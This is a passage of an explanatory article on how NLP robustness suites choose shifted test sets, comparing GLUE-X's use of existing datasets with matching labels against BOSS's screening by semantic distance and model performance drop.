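# Choosing shifted test sets for NLP robustness suites by semantic distance and difficulty

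## What a shifted test set is and why it has to be chosen

Out-of-distribution robustness in natural language processing (NLP) is how well a language model keeps its accuracy on text that differs from its training data. Researchers measure it with robustness suites, collections of datasets in which they train a model on one dataset and test it on others, called shifted test sets, whose text comes from different sources. They must choose which datasets to use as test sets. GLUE-X (2022–2023) used existing datasets whose labels matched the tasks in GLUE, a popular language-understanding benchmark. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, built a suite called BOSS by measuring how far candidate datasets were from the training data and how poorly a trained model performed on them. The choice can greatly change the measured robustness, as the same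 model in the BOSS experiments scored 95.63 on one candidate test set and 47.38 on another.

### Training on one dataset, testing on another

For decades, researchers usually collected labelled examples, split them at random, trained a model on one part and tested it on the rest. Scores on such splits rose quickly. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of 449 papers, notes that results on GLUE went from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 less than a year later. Over the same period, other researchers kept finding high-scoring models that failed when the genre, the topic or the writers changed. A random split tends to hide these failures because the quirks of the training data also appear in the test data.

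The models discussed here are first pretrained on large amounts of text, then fine-tuned, or trained further on labelled examples of one task. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model T5-large on 30,000 Amazon product reviews, split equally among negative, neutral and positive. The model scored 90.94 on a separate set of 38,905 Amazon reviews. With no further training, it scored 49.90 on a set of tweets called SemEval. Random guessing among three equally common labels would score about 33.

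The Amazon reviews are the training dataset, also called in-distribution (ID), and the model's score on their test split is the reference score. The tweets are the shifted, or out-of-distribution (OOD), dataset, which is for the same task but has examples from a different distribution. The performance drop is the trained model's reference score minus its score on the shifted dataset, here 90.94 − 49.90 = 41.04 points. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues) describes such drops as the usual evidence of how well a model generalises to test data from other domains. A drop can also be negative. The Amazon model scored 92.69 on IMDb, a set of movie reviews with no neutral class, 1.75 points higher than on Amazon's test split.

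### Three kinds of shift

A dataset of texts x and their correct labels y is a sample from a joint distribution p(x, y). *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing* (Yang, Song et al., 2023) defines out-of-distribution as the case where the training and test distributions differ. Since p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x), the difference can lie in the distribution of texts, p(x), in how labels depend on texts, p(y|x), or in both. A change in how common each label is, p(y), is called label shift.

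| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x), the texts; the right label for any given text stays the same | Training text: "The blender arrived cracked." Test text: "ugh blender died already lol". Any reader would call both negative. |
| Label shift | p(y), how common each label is | A third of the training reviews are negative, but nine in ten messages to an airline's complaints desk are. |
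| Concept shift | p(y\|x), which label counts as right for a given text | One dataset marks a friendly insult as toxic because it is rude; another marks it as harmless because it is not hate speech. |

Most robustness tests target covariate shift, where the wording or subject changes but the correct answers do not. A model that has learned the task should still do well, so a drop in its score points to something it failed to learn. Under concept shift, the same drop may only mean that two groups of annotators followed different instructions.

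Real datasets seldom separate the three kinds of shift. Li and colleagues group research on new domains, dataset biases and adversarial attacks under covariate shift, but warn that some ways of producing the data break the assumption that p(y|x) and p(y) stay fixed. For example, an automatic attack can alter a sentence so much that human readers would no longer give it the original label. The meaning of a label can also differ between sentiment datasets. In BOSS, a neutral Amazon text is a whole review whose writer gave three stars. In SST, a neutral text is a single sentence from a movie review whose sentiment rating fell in the middle fifth of a scale from 0 to 1. The shared label "neutral" doesn't show whether the two rules are equivalent. Label shift is easier to control. Yuan and colleagues discarded surplus examples from the larger classes of the SemEval tweets until all three classes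 were the same size.

Yang and colleagues report a consensus that the field lacks a standard definition of out-of-distribution examples. Their survey itself uses two criteria. Under the second, data counts as out-of-distribution when a classifier performs significantly worse on it because of the shift. A dataset on which a model performs just as well can therefore be out-of-distribution under the first criterion but not the second.

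### Putting a number on distance

To measure how far apart two datasets are, a designer first has to represent their sentences as points in space. A neural network can do this by computing a sentence embedding, a list of numbers, often about a thousand, that serve as the sentence's coordinates. A good network places sentences with similar meanings in similar directions from the origin.

Cosine similarity compares two such directions. For embeddings h₁ and h₂ it is

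cos(h₁, h₂) = (h₁ · h₂) / (‖h₁‖ ‖h₂‖),

the sum of the products of matching coordinates, divided by the product of the two lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96; (3, 4) and (4, −3) stand at right angles and have a cosine of 0. Identical directions give 1 and opposite ones −1.

BOSS computes its distances with a network from *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021). The supervised version learns from sentences for which annotators had written an entailment, which must be true if the sentence is true, and a contradiction, which must then be false. Training moves each sentence's embedding closer to that of its entailment and further from those of its contradiction and the other sentences in the batch.

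To compare datasets with SimCSE, which compares sentences, Yuan and colleagues embedded every example in each dataset, averaged each dataset's embeddings, and took the cosine between the two averages. The semantic similarity score is this cosine multiplied by 100, and a lower score means a greater semantic distance. Amazon reviews and SemEval tweets score 24.74, while SST and IMDb, both sets of movie reviews, score 84.62.

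### Text has no dial

Researchers have to choose shifted test sets for text because they can't increase the shift by small degrees, as they can with images. They can gradually blur a photograph of a dog, and it will still show the same dog. Li and colleagues describe attempts to do something similar with text by adding a small amount of noise to a word's embedding. No word sits at the resulting point, so the method has to use the nearest real word, which may well mean something else.

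Gao and colleagues met the same difficulty when they made pairs of slightly different versions of one sentence to teach a network that the two belong together. They judged each method of making pairs by how well the resulting similarity scores agreed with human ratings on a standard test. Feeding in the same sentence twice, with random noise only inside the network, gave a correlation of 82.5 on a scale to 100. Replacing a word with a synonym gave 77.4, and deleting a single word gave 75.9. They attributed the general difficulty to the discrete nature of language. Even the smallest deletion, a single word, can reverse a sentence's meaning if that word is "not".

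The amount of shift is easier to control with misspellings, since a program can scramble one letter in a hundred or one in ten. But misspellings cover only one narrow kind of change, and Li and colleagues caution that artificial alterations can produce text that rarely occurs naturally. A designer who wants to test the shift from product reviews to tweets has to find real tweets.

Suites therefore reuse datasets that other people made for other purposes. BOSS's sources include Reuters news stories with the names marked, legal contracts, and quiz questions paired with Google search results. Each dataset has its own subject matter, sentence length, annotation rules and intrinsic difficulty, meaning how hard it is even for people or for a model trained on it. Changing the dataset changes all of these together. For example, SemEval's tweets differ from Amazon's reviews in topic and register,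 and are on average little more than a third as long.

A candidate dataset is one that designers consider before they apply their selection criteria. Its text source is the label they give to its origin. For sentiment, BOSS has four text sources: product, movie, Twitter and adversarial. Unlike the others, "adversarial" names a method of construction rather than a place where people write. An adversarially built dataset consists of examples that somebody wrote, altered or kept because some model got them wrong.

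### How researchers chose before the suites

Yuan and colleagues went through the references of two earlier reviews, one by Hupkes and colleagues, and tabulated the datasets in 25 works on robustness, including GLUE-X. These works use many of the same datasets. Twelve deal with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and all twelve use the MNLI dataset. All seven works on question answering use SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Eight of the nine on sentiment use IMDb or an edited version of it.

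The table also shows that a dataset is shifted only relative to a particular training dataset. IMDb and CoNLL, the set of Reuters stories, are each the training dataset in one row and the shifted dataset in another.

Yuan and colleagues conclude from this record that earlier selection was heuristic and driven by popularity. The table lists datasets without the reasons for choosing them, so popularity is an inference, though a natural one, from how often the same datasets recur. At least one of the 25 works did state its reasons. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) accepted a dataset if they could split it using its metadata or pair it with a similar dataset that had arisen in a different way.

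The pairing they used for sentiment was SST-2, a two-label version of SST, with IMDb. Both consist of movie reviews, but SST-2 holds pithy remarks by professional critics and IMDb full-length reviews by the public. For the metadata route they took restaurant reviews from Yelp and sorted them by cuisine into American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese. They treated other tasks in the same spirit, dividing MNLI by genre and a reading-comprehension set, ReCoRD, by newspaper. Then they trained on one part and tested on another. Some of their results for BERT Base, a pretrained model of modest size, look like this:

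| Task and measure | Trained on | Tested on | Reference score | Score on shifted data | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (accuracy) | SST-2 | IMDb | 91.9 | 87.5 | 4.4 |
| Sentiment (accuracy) | Yelp, American | Yelp, Japanese | 90.8 | 92.0 | −1.2 |
| Inference (accuracy) | MNLI, telephone | MNLI, letters | 81.4 | 82.3 | −0.9 |
| Sentence similarity (correlation) | News headlines | News paraphrases | 87.0 | 69.9 | 17.1 |
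| Reading comprehension (exact match) | Daily Mail | CNN | 48.2 | 51.8 | −3.6 |

Hendrycks and colleagues reasonably took the small changes as evidence that pretrained models are robust, because older models often lost far more on the same data. In one pairing of picture captions with video captions, an older type of network fell by 37.4 points, while BERT Base fell by 2.3. But some changes may also be small because the test sets differ little from the training data. For example, people who review ramen may not write very differently from people who review burgers.

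The last row of the table has a different explanation. The model trained on Daily Mail articles did better on CNN articles than on its own test split, and the model trained on CNN also did better on CNN (53.2) than on the Daily Mail (46.7). Hendrycks and colleagues read this as a sign that the two test sets differ in difficulty. Part of a performance drop can therefore come from a harder test set rather than from shift.

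### Three answers to the problem of choice

One answer is that a shifted test set only needs the same labels as the training data and text from a different domain. On this view, models will encounter such differences in use, so a small drop in performance is as legitimate a finding as a large one. GLUE-X is based on this view, and the pairings of Hendrycks and colleagues are close to it.

Yuan and colleagues argue that designers must measure both distance and difficulty. If designers don't check distance, they say, a dataset meant to be shifted may be so similar to the training data that it is just an in-distribution test. They give SST and IMDb as an example. And if the shifts are too easy, models will look more robust than they are.

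Measuring semantic distance and difficulty may not settle which test sets to include. The designers still decide which candidates to consider, which text sources count as different, which network to use for the embeddings, and which model to use as the probe model, whose scores on the candidates determine which ones are included. If other reasonable decisions would have led to a different suite, the criteria mostly reflect the designers' choices.

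## The case for existing datasets with matching labels: GLUE-X

The simplest way to build a robustness suite is to add test sets from other sources to a benchmark that many researchers already train on. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this with GLUE. It keeps GLUE's training data and scoring rules, and adds popular datasets from other domains with matching label types. It sets no minimum semantic distance or difficulty for candidate datasets.

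### Eight tasks and their test sets

GLUE has nine tasks, and GLUE-X covers eight of them:

| Task | Training dataset | Shifted datasets (number of examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text positive or negative? | SST-2, from movie reviews | IMDb (50,000), Yelp (598,000), Amazon (4,000,000), Flipkart (205,041) |
| Is the sentence acceptable English? | CoLA, from linguistics publications | Grammar Test (304,277) |
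| How similar are two sentences? | STS-B, from headlines, captions and forums | SICK (9,840) |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | MNLI, from five genres | MNLI-mismatched (9,832), SNLI (570,152), SICK (9,840) |
| Does the sentence answer the question? | QNLI, from Wikipedia | NewsQA, rebuilt (119,525) |
| Does one sentence follow from another or not? | RTE, from news and Wikipedia | SciTail (26,527), HANS (60,000) |
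| Do two sentences mean the same? | MRPC, from news | QQP (404,276), Twitter (16,777) |
| Do two questions mean the same? | QQP, from the website Quora | MRPC (4,076), Twitter (16,777) |

The ninth task, WNLI, tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. Yang and colleagues left it out because it has too little in-domain data, with only 634 training examples, for them to construct a shifted test.

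The reported number of shifted datasets in *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) varies. The preprint's abstract gives 13. The abstract in the published paper gives 15, but the one in the ACL Anthology, the publisher's online archive, still gives 13. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, gives 16. The table above has 14 different datasets in 16 pairings. The authors probably counted SICK twice because it serves two tasks with different sets of labels. That would bring the total to 15, and would bring the preprint's 12 different datasets to 13.

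### Making the labels match

Few of these datasets had exactly the labels that GLUE-X needed, and some took real work to match. SICK needed the least change. Its label for each sentence pair is the average of ten annotators' ratings on a five-point scale, which is often a fraction. Yang and colleagues rounded these labels to whole numbers from 0 to 4, so that similarity became a choice among five classes, in line with the suite's other classification tasks. Rounding loses some information. Pairs labeled 2.6 and 3.4 end up in the same class, while pairs labeled 2.4 and 2.6 end up in different ones.

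NewsQA, which consists of questions about news articles with the answers marked in the text, needed more rebuilding. The task in QNLI is to decide whether a single sentence contains the answer to a question, so Yang and colleagues converted the NewsQA items into question-and-sentence pairs. The converted items are about news but keep QNLI's form, as a test of a change in domain requires.

GLUE-X introduces only one new shifted set, Grammar Test. Its sentences come from multiple-choice questions in English exams for Chinese high schools, found on a public website, with each gap filled by one of the options. A sentence is labelled acceptable if that option is correct and unacceptable otherwise. English teachers supplied the answer key.

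GLUE-X uses MRPC and QQP as each other's shifted test sets, so it needed no new text for either. Both datasets contain pairs of texts labeled by whether they mean the same thing, but MRPC's texts are statements from the news and QQP's are questions from the public.

Two datasets can share a label type and still have different tasks. In the preprint, Yang and colleagues also tested models trained on the paraphrase sets, MRPC and QQP, on the entailment sets, RTE and HANS, and tested the RTE model on the paraphrase sets. All of these datasets have two labels, but the labels mean different things. "A dog chased a cat through the park" entails "A dog chased a cat", but the two are not paraphrases, because the first contains more information. A model that had learned paraphrase perfectly would answer no, which would be wrong under RTE's labels. This is concept shift, caused by the pairing of the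 datasets.

In the published version Yang and colleagues dropped these pairings and brought in SciTail, which draws on school science questions, and pairs of tweets. The scores of ELECTRA-large, the best fine-tuned model in both versions, changed a good deal:

| Training dataset | Shifted score, preprint | Shifted score, published version |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 71.40 | 78.74 |
| MRPC | 53.61 | 69.96 |
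| QQP | 60.94 | 77.24 |
| Average over all eight tasks | 69.68 | 74.62 |

The model's scores on the other five tasks are identical in the two versions, so nearly all of the five-point rise in the average comes from new test sets for three tasks. Some of the new sets may also just be easier. Both selections met the requirement of matching label types, and the same model's measured robustness depended on which one the designers used.

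### Three test sets, three different shifts

MNLI-mismatched is about as close to pure covariate shift as real text gets. MNLI contains sentences from ten genres, and people wrote the second sentence of each pair under the same instructions, so the labels should mean the same thing in every genre. Five genres went into the training data, and the mismatched set comes from the other five. But the shift is small. Hendrycks and colleagues had already found that a model trained on MNLI's telephone conversations did slightly better on its letters than on the conversations. GLUE also reports results on this set, so including it gives GLUE users little new information.

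McCoy and colleagues generated the sentences in HANS from templates to catch models that assume one sentence follows from another if it reuses the same words. For example, "The judge behind the lawyer sneezed" contains every word of "The lawyer sneezed" in the same order, but does not entail it. This shortcut often gives the right answer in ordinary training data, but it gives the wrong answer half the time in HANS.

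By the definitions above, this is still covariate shift, because any competent reader of English would give a HANS pair the same label in any dataset. But the link between the label and one surface feature, shared words, does change. A drop in score on HANS is therefore good evidence that a model relies on that feature. It is weaker evidence about how the model handles text from a new domain, because people don't normally write sentences like those in HANS.

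Grammar Test probably mixes all three kinds of shift. Its texts are short dialogues or several sentences long, whereas CoLA's are mostly single sentences, so p(x) differs. The label balance probably differs too. About 70% of CoLA's sentences are acceptable, while a multiple-choice question has one correct option and usually three incorrect ones. If GLUE-X uses all the options, most of Grammar Test's examples are labeled unacceptable.

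The meaning of "acceptable" also seems to differ. GLUE-X gives "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't" as an unacceptable item. A linguist might say that the question is fine but that "yes" clashes with "isn't" in the answer. Exam writers also include wrong options that are grammatical but make no sense in context. CoLA's labels come from linguists' judgements about sentence structure. A model can learn those judgements well and still fail an exam that also tests vocabulary and common sense.

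### Distance, measured after the selection

Yang and colleagues measured how far the shifted sets were from the training data, but they used the distances to describe the suite, not to choose its members. Their main measure is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two whole collections of embeddings. They drew the same number of sentences from each dataset, embedded them with a pretrained model such as RoBERTa-base, calculated the MMD, and averaged the result over several draws.

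Let x₁, …, xₘ be the embeddings from one dataset and y₁, …, yₙ those from the other. The formula is

MMD² = [1 / (m(m−1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / (n(n−1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / (mn)] Σᵢ,ⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The kernel k takes two embeddings and returns a number that is typically larger the closer they are. The first term is the average closeness of two different sentences in the first dataset, and the second term is the same average for the second dataset. The third term subtracts twice the average closeness between a sentence from one dataset and a sentence from the other.

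Suppose the average closeness within each dataset is 0.7. If the two datasets are alike, the average closeness between them is also about 0.7, and MMD² is 0.7 + 0.7 − 1.4 = 0. If the average between them is only 0.2, MMD² is 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 1.0. With a kernel that ranges from 0 to 1, MMD² cannot exceed 2. Several GLUE-X values are higher, so the GLUE-X results have no familiar scale and are useful mainly for comparison with one another.

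The second measure is word overlap, a score from 0 to 1 for how much vocabulary two datasets share. It can rank datasets differently from MMD. MNLI-mismatched is much closer to MNLI's training data than SNLI is by MMD (0.037 against 0.56), but SNLI is closer by word overlap (0.18 against 0.097). SST-2's overlap with Amazon's four million reviews is only 0.011, although both consist of opinions about products or films. The size of the Amazon dataset may explain part of this, because a larger collection contains more rare words and misspellings.

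In the preprint, Yang and colleagues claim that performance decays more as the distribution shift grows, and they cite these measurements as support. They add that CoLA is the hardest task because its test set differs most from its training data. The published distances, set beside ELECTRA-large's scores, look like this:

| Training dataset | MMD to each shifted dataset | Average MMD | Reference score | Shifted score | Drop |
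|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | NewsQA 0.2 | 0.20 | 93.65 | 80.44 | 13.21 |
| CoLA | Grammar Test 0.23 | 0.23 | 74.33 | 37.85 | 36.48 |
| MNLI | mismatched 0.037, SNLI 0.56, SICK 2.0 | 0.87 | 89.29 | 76.94 | 12.35 |
| QQP | MRPC 1.3, Twitter 0.66 | 0.98 | 89.84 | 77.24 | 12.60 |
| MRPC | QQP 1.3, Twitter 1.1 | 1.20 | 92.60 | 69.96 | 22.64 |
| STS-B | SICK 1.3 | 1.30 | 88.06 | 81.14 | 6.92 |
| RTE | SciTail 0.48, HANS 2.6 | 1.54 | 88.45 | 78.74 | 9.71 |
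| SST-2 | IMDb 2.4, Yelp 2.2, Amazon 2.3, Flipkart 1.1 | 2.00 | 97.25 | 95.14 | 2.11 |

Across the eight tasks, larger distances go with smaller drops. The rank correlation between average MMD and drop is about −0.76, where the claim would need a positive number. CoLA has by far the largest drop and the second-smallest distance. It also has the second-highest word overlap with its test set, 0.28, so the other measure doesn't rescue the explanation. At the other end, the sentiment model loses about two points on review sets that are among the most distant in the suite. (Its shifted score is the same as in the preprint, before Flipkart joined the suite, and may cover only the other three.)

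Eight points are not enough to conclude that distance protects a model, especially since the tasks differ in difficulty and scoring. CoLA uses Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing, while most of the other tasks use accuracy. Sentiment also carries over easily from one kind of review to another, because a word like "terrible" is negative whether the review is of a film or a toaster.

A fairer test would hold the task fixed and compare, for example, the same MNLI model's scores on MNLI's mismatched set, SNLI and SICK, whose distances range from 0.037 to 2. The task scores don't allow this comparison because they average over all of a task's shifted sets. The claim might still hold within tasks, but the published numbers are evidence against it between tasks.

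MRPC and QQP also show that distance alone can't predict a drop. The distance between them is 1.3 in either direction, yet the model trained on MRPC loses 22.64 points on its shifted sets and the model trained on QQP loses 12.60. QQP has about a hundred times as many examples, which may help its model. Both models share a second shifted set, Twitter, which is closer to QQP than to MRPC, so the comparison isn't exact.

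### How people and models scored

Yang and colleagues also measured human performance, under conditions meant to match those of the models. A crowdsourcing company recruited annotators who held either an undergraduate degree in English or a doctorate from an English-speaking country. The annotators read basic instructions and a few examples from the training dataset, then labelled 1,000 items from each shifted dataset. Two people labelled each item, except in SICK, where ten did, as in the original data collection. Agreement between annotators averaged 0.857 across the shifted datasets.

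This design is useful because the annotators learned the labels from the training dataset. If a shifted dataset applied a different rule, annotators who followed the training dataset's rule would lose points too. This seems to have happened on Grammar Test, where the human score is 58.98, more than 20 points below the next-lowest human score. The annotators had degrees in English, so either the exam items are hard to judge or CoLA's examples are a poor guide to the answer key.

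Yang and colleagues report an average human score of 80.14, compared with 74.62 for ELECTRA-large. They note that more than 20 single models had beaten the human baseline on GLUE's own leaderboard. They take the contrast as a sign that high GLUE scores may be relatively superficial.

The human figures are not fully reliable. The eight human task scores in the published appendix average 81.31, not 80.14. They also match the preprint's scores to the second decimal, although the test sets for RTE, MRPC and QQP changed between the two versions, so some are probably left over from the old test sets. People still lead on average, by 5.5 or 6.7 points depending on which average is used, but ELECTRA-large beats them on sentiment (95.14 to 92.36) and narrowly on similarity (81.14 to 80.28).

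All 19 fine-tuned models did worse on the shifted data than on GLUE. Yang and colleagues report an average decay of 20.05%, measured as a percentage of the reference score. ELECTRA-large had the smallest drop, from 89.18 to 74.62 (16.33%), and the smallest version of GPT-2 had the largest, from 79.30 to 61.16 (22.88%). The average weights every task equally, so Grammar Test alone makes up an eighth of it. The paper's count of 21 models also includes GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which were given a few examples in the prompt instead of being fine-tuned.

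GLUE-X's tuning method might exaggerate the drops a little. For each task, GLUE-X tried several training settings and kept the model that scored best on in-distribution data. The reference scores come from GLUE's validation sets, so if GLUE-X also used those sets to choose the model, the reference scores are slightly too high. GLUE-X did not use the shifted sets to choose the model, which is correct for a robustness test.

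### Why a designer might prefer this method

The best argument for GLUE-X is that its designers did not look for datasets on which models fail. Performance might therefore not have dropped at all, and for sentiment it dropped by only 2.11 points, with one model outscoring people. A rule that required a large drop would have removed the datasets that produced this finding about sentiment models. Yang and colleagues also avoided adversarially built datasets such as Adversarial NLI and Dynabench, arguing that these test robustness and stability more than generalisation.

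Most of the text is also natural, which matters to anyone who wants to use a model. People wrote the Yelp reviews, tweets and Quora questions for their own reasons. A company that trains a sentiment model on film reviews and then applies it to shop reviews will encounter text much like Amazon's or Flipkart's. If the model works, the company has little reason to care how far that text lies from the training data in some embedding space.

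Keeping GLUE's training data also lets researchers test the many models already trained on it without retraining them, and see which GLUE results carry over to the new sets. BERT-large leads T5-small, a model less than a fifth of its size, by 2.91 points on GLUE but by only 0.37 on GLUE-X. A difference in training data can't explain a change like this, since both benchmarks use the same training data. ELECTRA-base beats GPT2-large on both benchmarks with about a seventh of the parameters. Yang and colleagues conclude from comparisons of this kind that a model's architecture mattered somewhat more than its size.

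Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher GLUE scores usually did better on the shifted data. The relation was roughly linear overall but extremely weak for MRPC and QQP. The preprint, which used different test sets, even found an inverse relation for MRPC. So whether GLUE scores predict robustness depends partly on which shifted sets a designer picks, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

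Yuan and colleagues object that this kind of selection follows popularity, and Yang and colleagues do describe the datasets they adopted for GLUE-X as popular. Popularity has advantages, since other researchers have used these datasets for years and have had time to find their errors, and published results exist for comparison. But it gives a designer no control over how much shift the suite contains. The distances in GLUE-X range seventyfold, from 0.037 for MNLI-mismatched to 2.6 for HANS, and both datasets are classed simply as out-of-distribution.

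Reusing GLUE also ties the suite to the size of GLUE's training sets and leaves some tasks with few shifted test sets. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes BOSS as having one large, diverse training dataset and three shifted datasets for every task. In GLUE-X, RTE has fewer than 3,000 labelled examples in all, and three of the eight tasks have only one shifted set. With only one, a designer can't tell whether a low score reflects a general weakness of the model or a peculiarity of that dataset. CoLA's only shifted set is Grammar Test, whose label rule is the most doubtful in the suite.

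Choosing datasets by popularity can still mean choosing them partly because models fail on them. HANS, for example, became a standard test largely because models that did well on MNLI did so badly on it.

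## The case for screening by distance and difficulty: BOSS

BOSS openly uses a model's failures, along with semantic distance, to select its test sets. Yuan and colleagues publish both measurements even for the candidates they rejected, so readers can check the selection against them. For sentiment analysis, the task they use to demonstrate the method, the model's scores lead to the datasets they chose, but the distances alone would have led to a different selection.

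### Two complaints about earlier tests

The first complaint is that researchers had paired datasets that were too alike, such as SST and IMDb. Both contain movie reviews, so a good score on one after training on the other shows little about how a model would handle tweets.

The second complaint is that the tests were too easy. The Amazon model loses nothing on IMDb but 41 points on the SemEval tweets, so a researcher who tested it only on IMDb would conclude that it loses nothing when the text changes.

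These are separate problems, because a dataset can be distant from the training data and still be easy. This is the best reason for adding difficulty as a second criterion. The similarity score between Amazon and IMDb is only 36.67, so a designer who checked only distance would have accepted IMDb as a good test for an Amazon model, then found no drop in performance.

Shared content may explain part of the high score on IMDb. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) shows this overlap by comparing passages from IMDb with passages from a collection of Amazon reviews. One passage mentions buying a DVD on amazon.com. Amazon sells films, and people review them there much as they do on IMDb.

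IMDb's labels probably explain another part. It has no neutral class, and neutral reviews are usually the hardest to classify. Suppose a model gets 95% of negative reviews right, 95% of positive ones and 83% of neutral ones. On a test with equal numbers of all three, it scores 91%. Without the neutral reviews, the same model scores 95%. Among the candidate test sets for the sentiment task, the Amazon model beat its reference score only on IMDb and DSC, a set of product reviews. These are also the only two candidates without a neutral class. So IMDb may be an easy test for an Amazon model mainly because it lacks that class.

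### Three principles and a protocol

Yuan and colleagues select datasets by three principles. The training dataset should be large and diverse enough to teach a model the task. Otherwise, a low score on tweets might only mean the model never learned to judge sentiment. The datasets for a task should come from different sources and differ in meaning, so the suite covers several kinds of shift. The shifts should also be challenging enough to leave room to measure progress.

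In practice, the protocol works roughly like this:

1. Gather existing datasets for the task, for example from Papers with Code, a website that listed papers together with their data, and convert them to a common set of labels.
2. Choose a large and varied training dataset that contains all of the labels.
3. Embed every example with SimCSE, average the embeddings within each dataset, and take the cosines between the averages to get the semantic similarity scores.
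4. Allow only one dataset from each text source, counting the source of the training dataset.
5. Drop candidates that are too similar to the training dataset.
6. Train the probe model on the training dataset and test it on the candidates.
7. Keep the three candidates with the largest performance drops.

The similarity score compares only the average of each dataset, so it ignores how widely the examples spread around that average. Yuan and colleagues also don't say what similarity score is too high, how many points a model has to lose, or what to do with a candidate that passes on difficulty but fails on distance. A designer who follows the steps on a new task will have to make some of these decisions by judgement.

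Leaving out a fixed cutoff for similarity is defensible, because the scores don't mean quite the same thing in every task. For natural language inference, Yuan and colleagues switched to a version of SimCSE trained without labelled sentence pairs, because the usual version had learned from inference datasets and might have been biased in comparing them. They also embedded only the first sentence or passage of each pair. A score of 50 from that procedure isn't directly comparable to a score of 50 between two sets of reviews. But this doesn't explain why they gave no threshold within a task or for the performance drop.

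### Choosing the sentiment datasets

The sentiment task started with seven candidates. The table lists them from most to least similar to Amazon, with the scores of a probe model trained on Amazon:

| Candidate | Text source | Classes | Training examples | Similarity to Amazon | Model's score | Drop | Role in BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Product | 3 | 30,000 | 100 | 90.94 | – | Training dataset |
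| DSC | Product | 2 | 92,244 | 86.02 | 95.63 | −4.69 | Rejected |
| DynaSent | Adversarial | 3 | 93,553 | 57.30 | 47.38 | 43.56 | Shifted dataset |
| Yelp | Product | 3 | 30,000 | 49.22 | 89.25 | 1.69 | Rejected |
| IMDb | Movie | 2 | 25,000 | 36.67 | 92.69 | −1.75 | Rejected |
| SST | Movie | 3 | 4,004 | 33.70 | 75.16 | 15.78 | Shifted dataset |
| SemEval | Twitter | 3 | 6,000 | 24.74 | 49.90 | 41.04 | Shifted dataset |

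The choice of training dataset is mostly straightforward. DSC and IMDb have no neutral training examples, and SemEval and SST are small, which leaves Amazon, Yelp and DynaSent. Amazon is more varied than Yelp because it covers 29 product categories. DynaSent has three times as many training examples as Amazon, but only because Yuan and colleagues had cut Amazon down to 10,000 reviews per class. DynaSent is also built adversarially. Yuan and colleagues passed over two large inference datasets, ANLI and WANLI, because these mainly contain adversarial and challenging features instead of general ones, and the same reason would apply to DynaSent.

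DSC and Yelp can't serve as shifted datasets because they have the same text source as Amazon, and BOSS allows only one dataset per source. SemEval is the only candidate from Twitter, and DynaSent is the only adversarial one. SST and IMDb are both movie reviews, so only one can stay. BOSS keeps SST, which is slightly less similar to Amazon than IMDb is and much harder for the model.

These three datasets are a sensible set of tests. They cover tweets, film critics' remarks, and sentences chosen or written to be difficult, and the model does clearly worse on all of them than on Amazon. A designer will learn more about where a sentiment model fails from them than from DSC, Yelp and IMDb.

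### What the distances decided

The similarity scores had very little influence on this result. Yuan and colleagues could not have selected the suite's three sentiment sets by setting a maximum similarity to Amazon. Any maximum that admits DynaSent must be at least 57.30, which also admits Yelp and IMDb. Lowering it enough to exclude IMDb would exclude DynaSent too and leave only two datasets. Taking the three most distant candidates would give SemEval, SST and IMDb instead.

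Requiring a minimum performance drop, set anywhere between 2 and 15 points, selects exactly DynaSent, SemEval and SST without using distances or text sources.

The text sources nearly determine the selection too. Once the designers exclude product reviews and accept the only Twitter set and the only adversarial set, they only have to choose between SST and IMDb. The cosine similarity scores for these two differ by just 2.97 points, while the model's scores differ by 17.53. Distance favours SST, but the choice would be hard to justify on such a small difference in similarity alone.

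DynaSent fits the protocol least well. Its similarity score with Yelp is 88.99, higher than the 84.62 between SST and IMDb that Yuan and colleagues criticise. They say only that DynaSent draws on several existing datasets. *Robustness in Large Language Models* describes the adversarial methods, meant to produce examples that ordinary sentiment models misclassify, but doesn't say where the sentences came from either. Given the high score, much of the text probably comes from Yelp reviews or something very similar.

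If so, DynaSent would have counted as product reviews under a label based on where people wrote the text. That is the same source as Amazon, so the rule of one dataset per source would have removed it. It stays because its label, "adversarial", refers to how its makers selected and wrote the examples. Yuan and colleagues also wanted an adversarial dataset for each language-understanding task, because they thought the literature lacked them. This aim isn't among the three principles. GLUE-X's designers, by contrast, left out adversarially built datasets.

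DynaSent is still worth including. The Amazon model scores 89.25 on Yelp and 47.38 on DynaSent, although the two datasets are very close by embedding distance, so subject matter can't explain much of the 42-point difference. The model must be failing on something else, such as DynaSent's short texts, its labels, or the tricky wording its makers looked for. These are worth testing, but they are separate from a dataset's semantic distance from the training data.

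Yelp is the reverse case. It shares the label "product" with Amazon but is less similar to Amazon than DynaSent is. A company might realistically face a shift from shop products to restaurants. The protocol excludes Yelp because of its label, and the model's small drop of 1.69 points would have excluded it anyway.

### How preparation affects the drops

The drops also depend on how Yuan and colleagues prepared the datasets. They removed all Amazon reviews with two or four stars before splitting the data, so the model's reference test contained no mildly positive or mildly negative reviews. They did the same with Yelp, and they removed SST examples in the second and fourth fifths of the sentiment scale.

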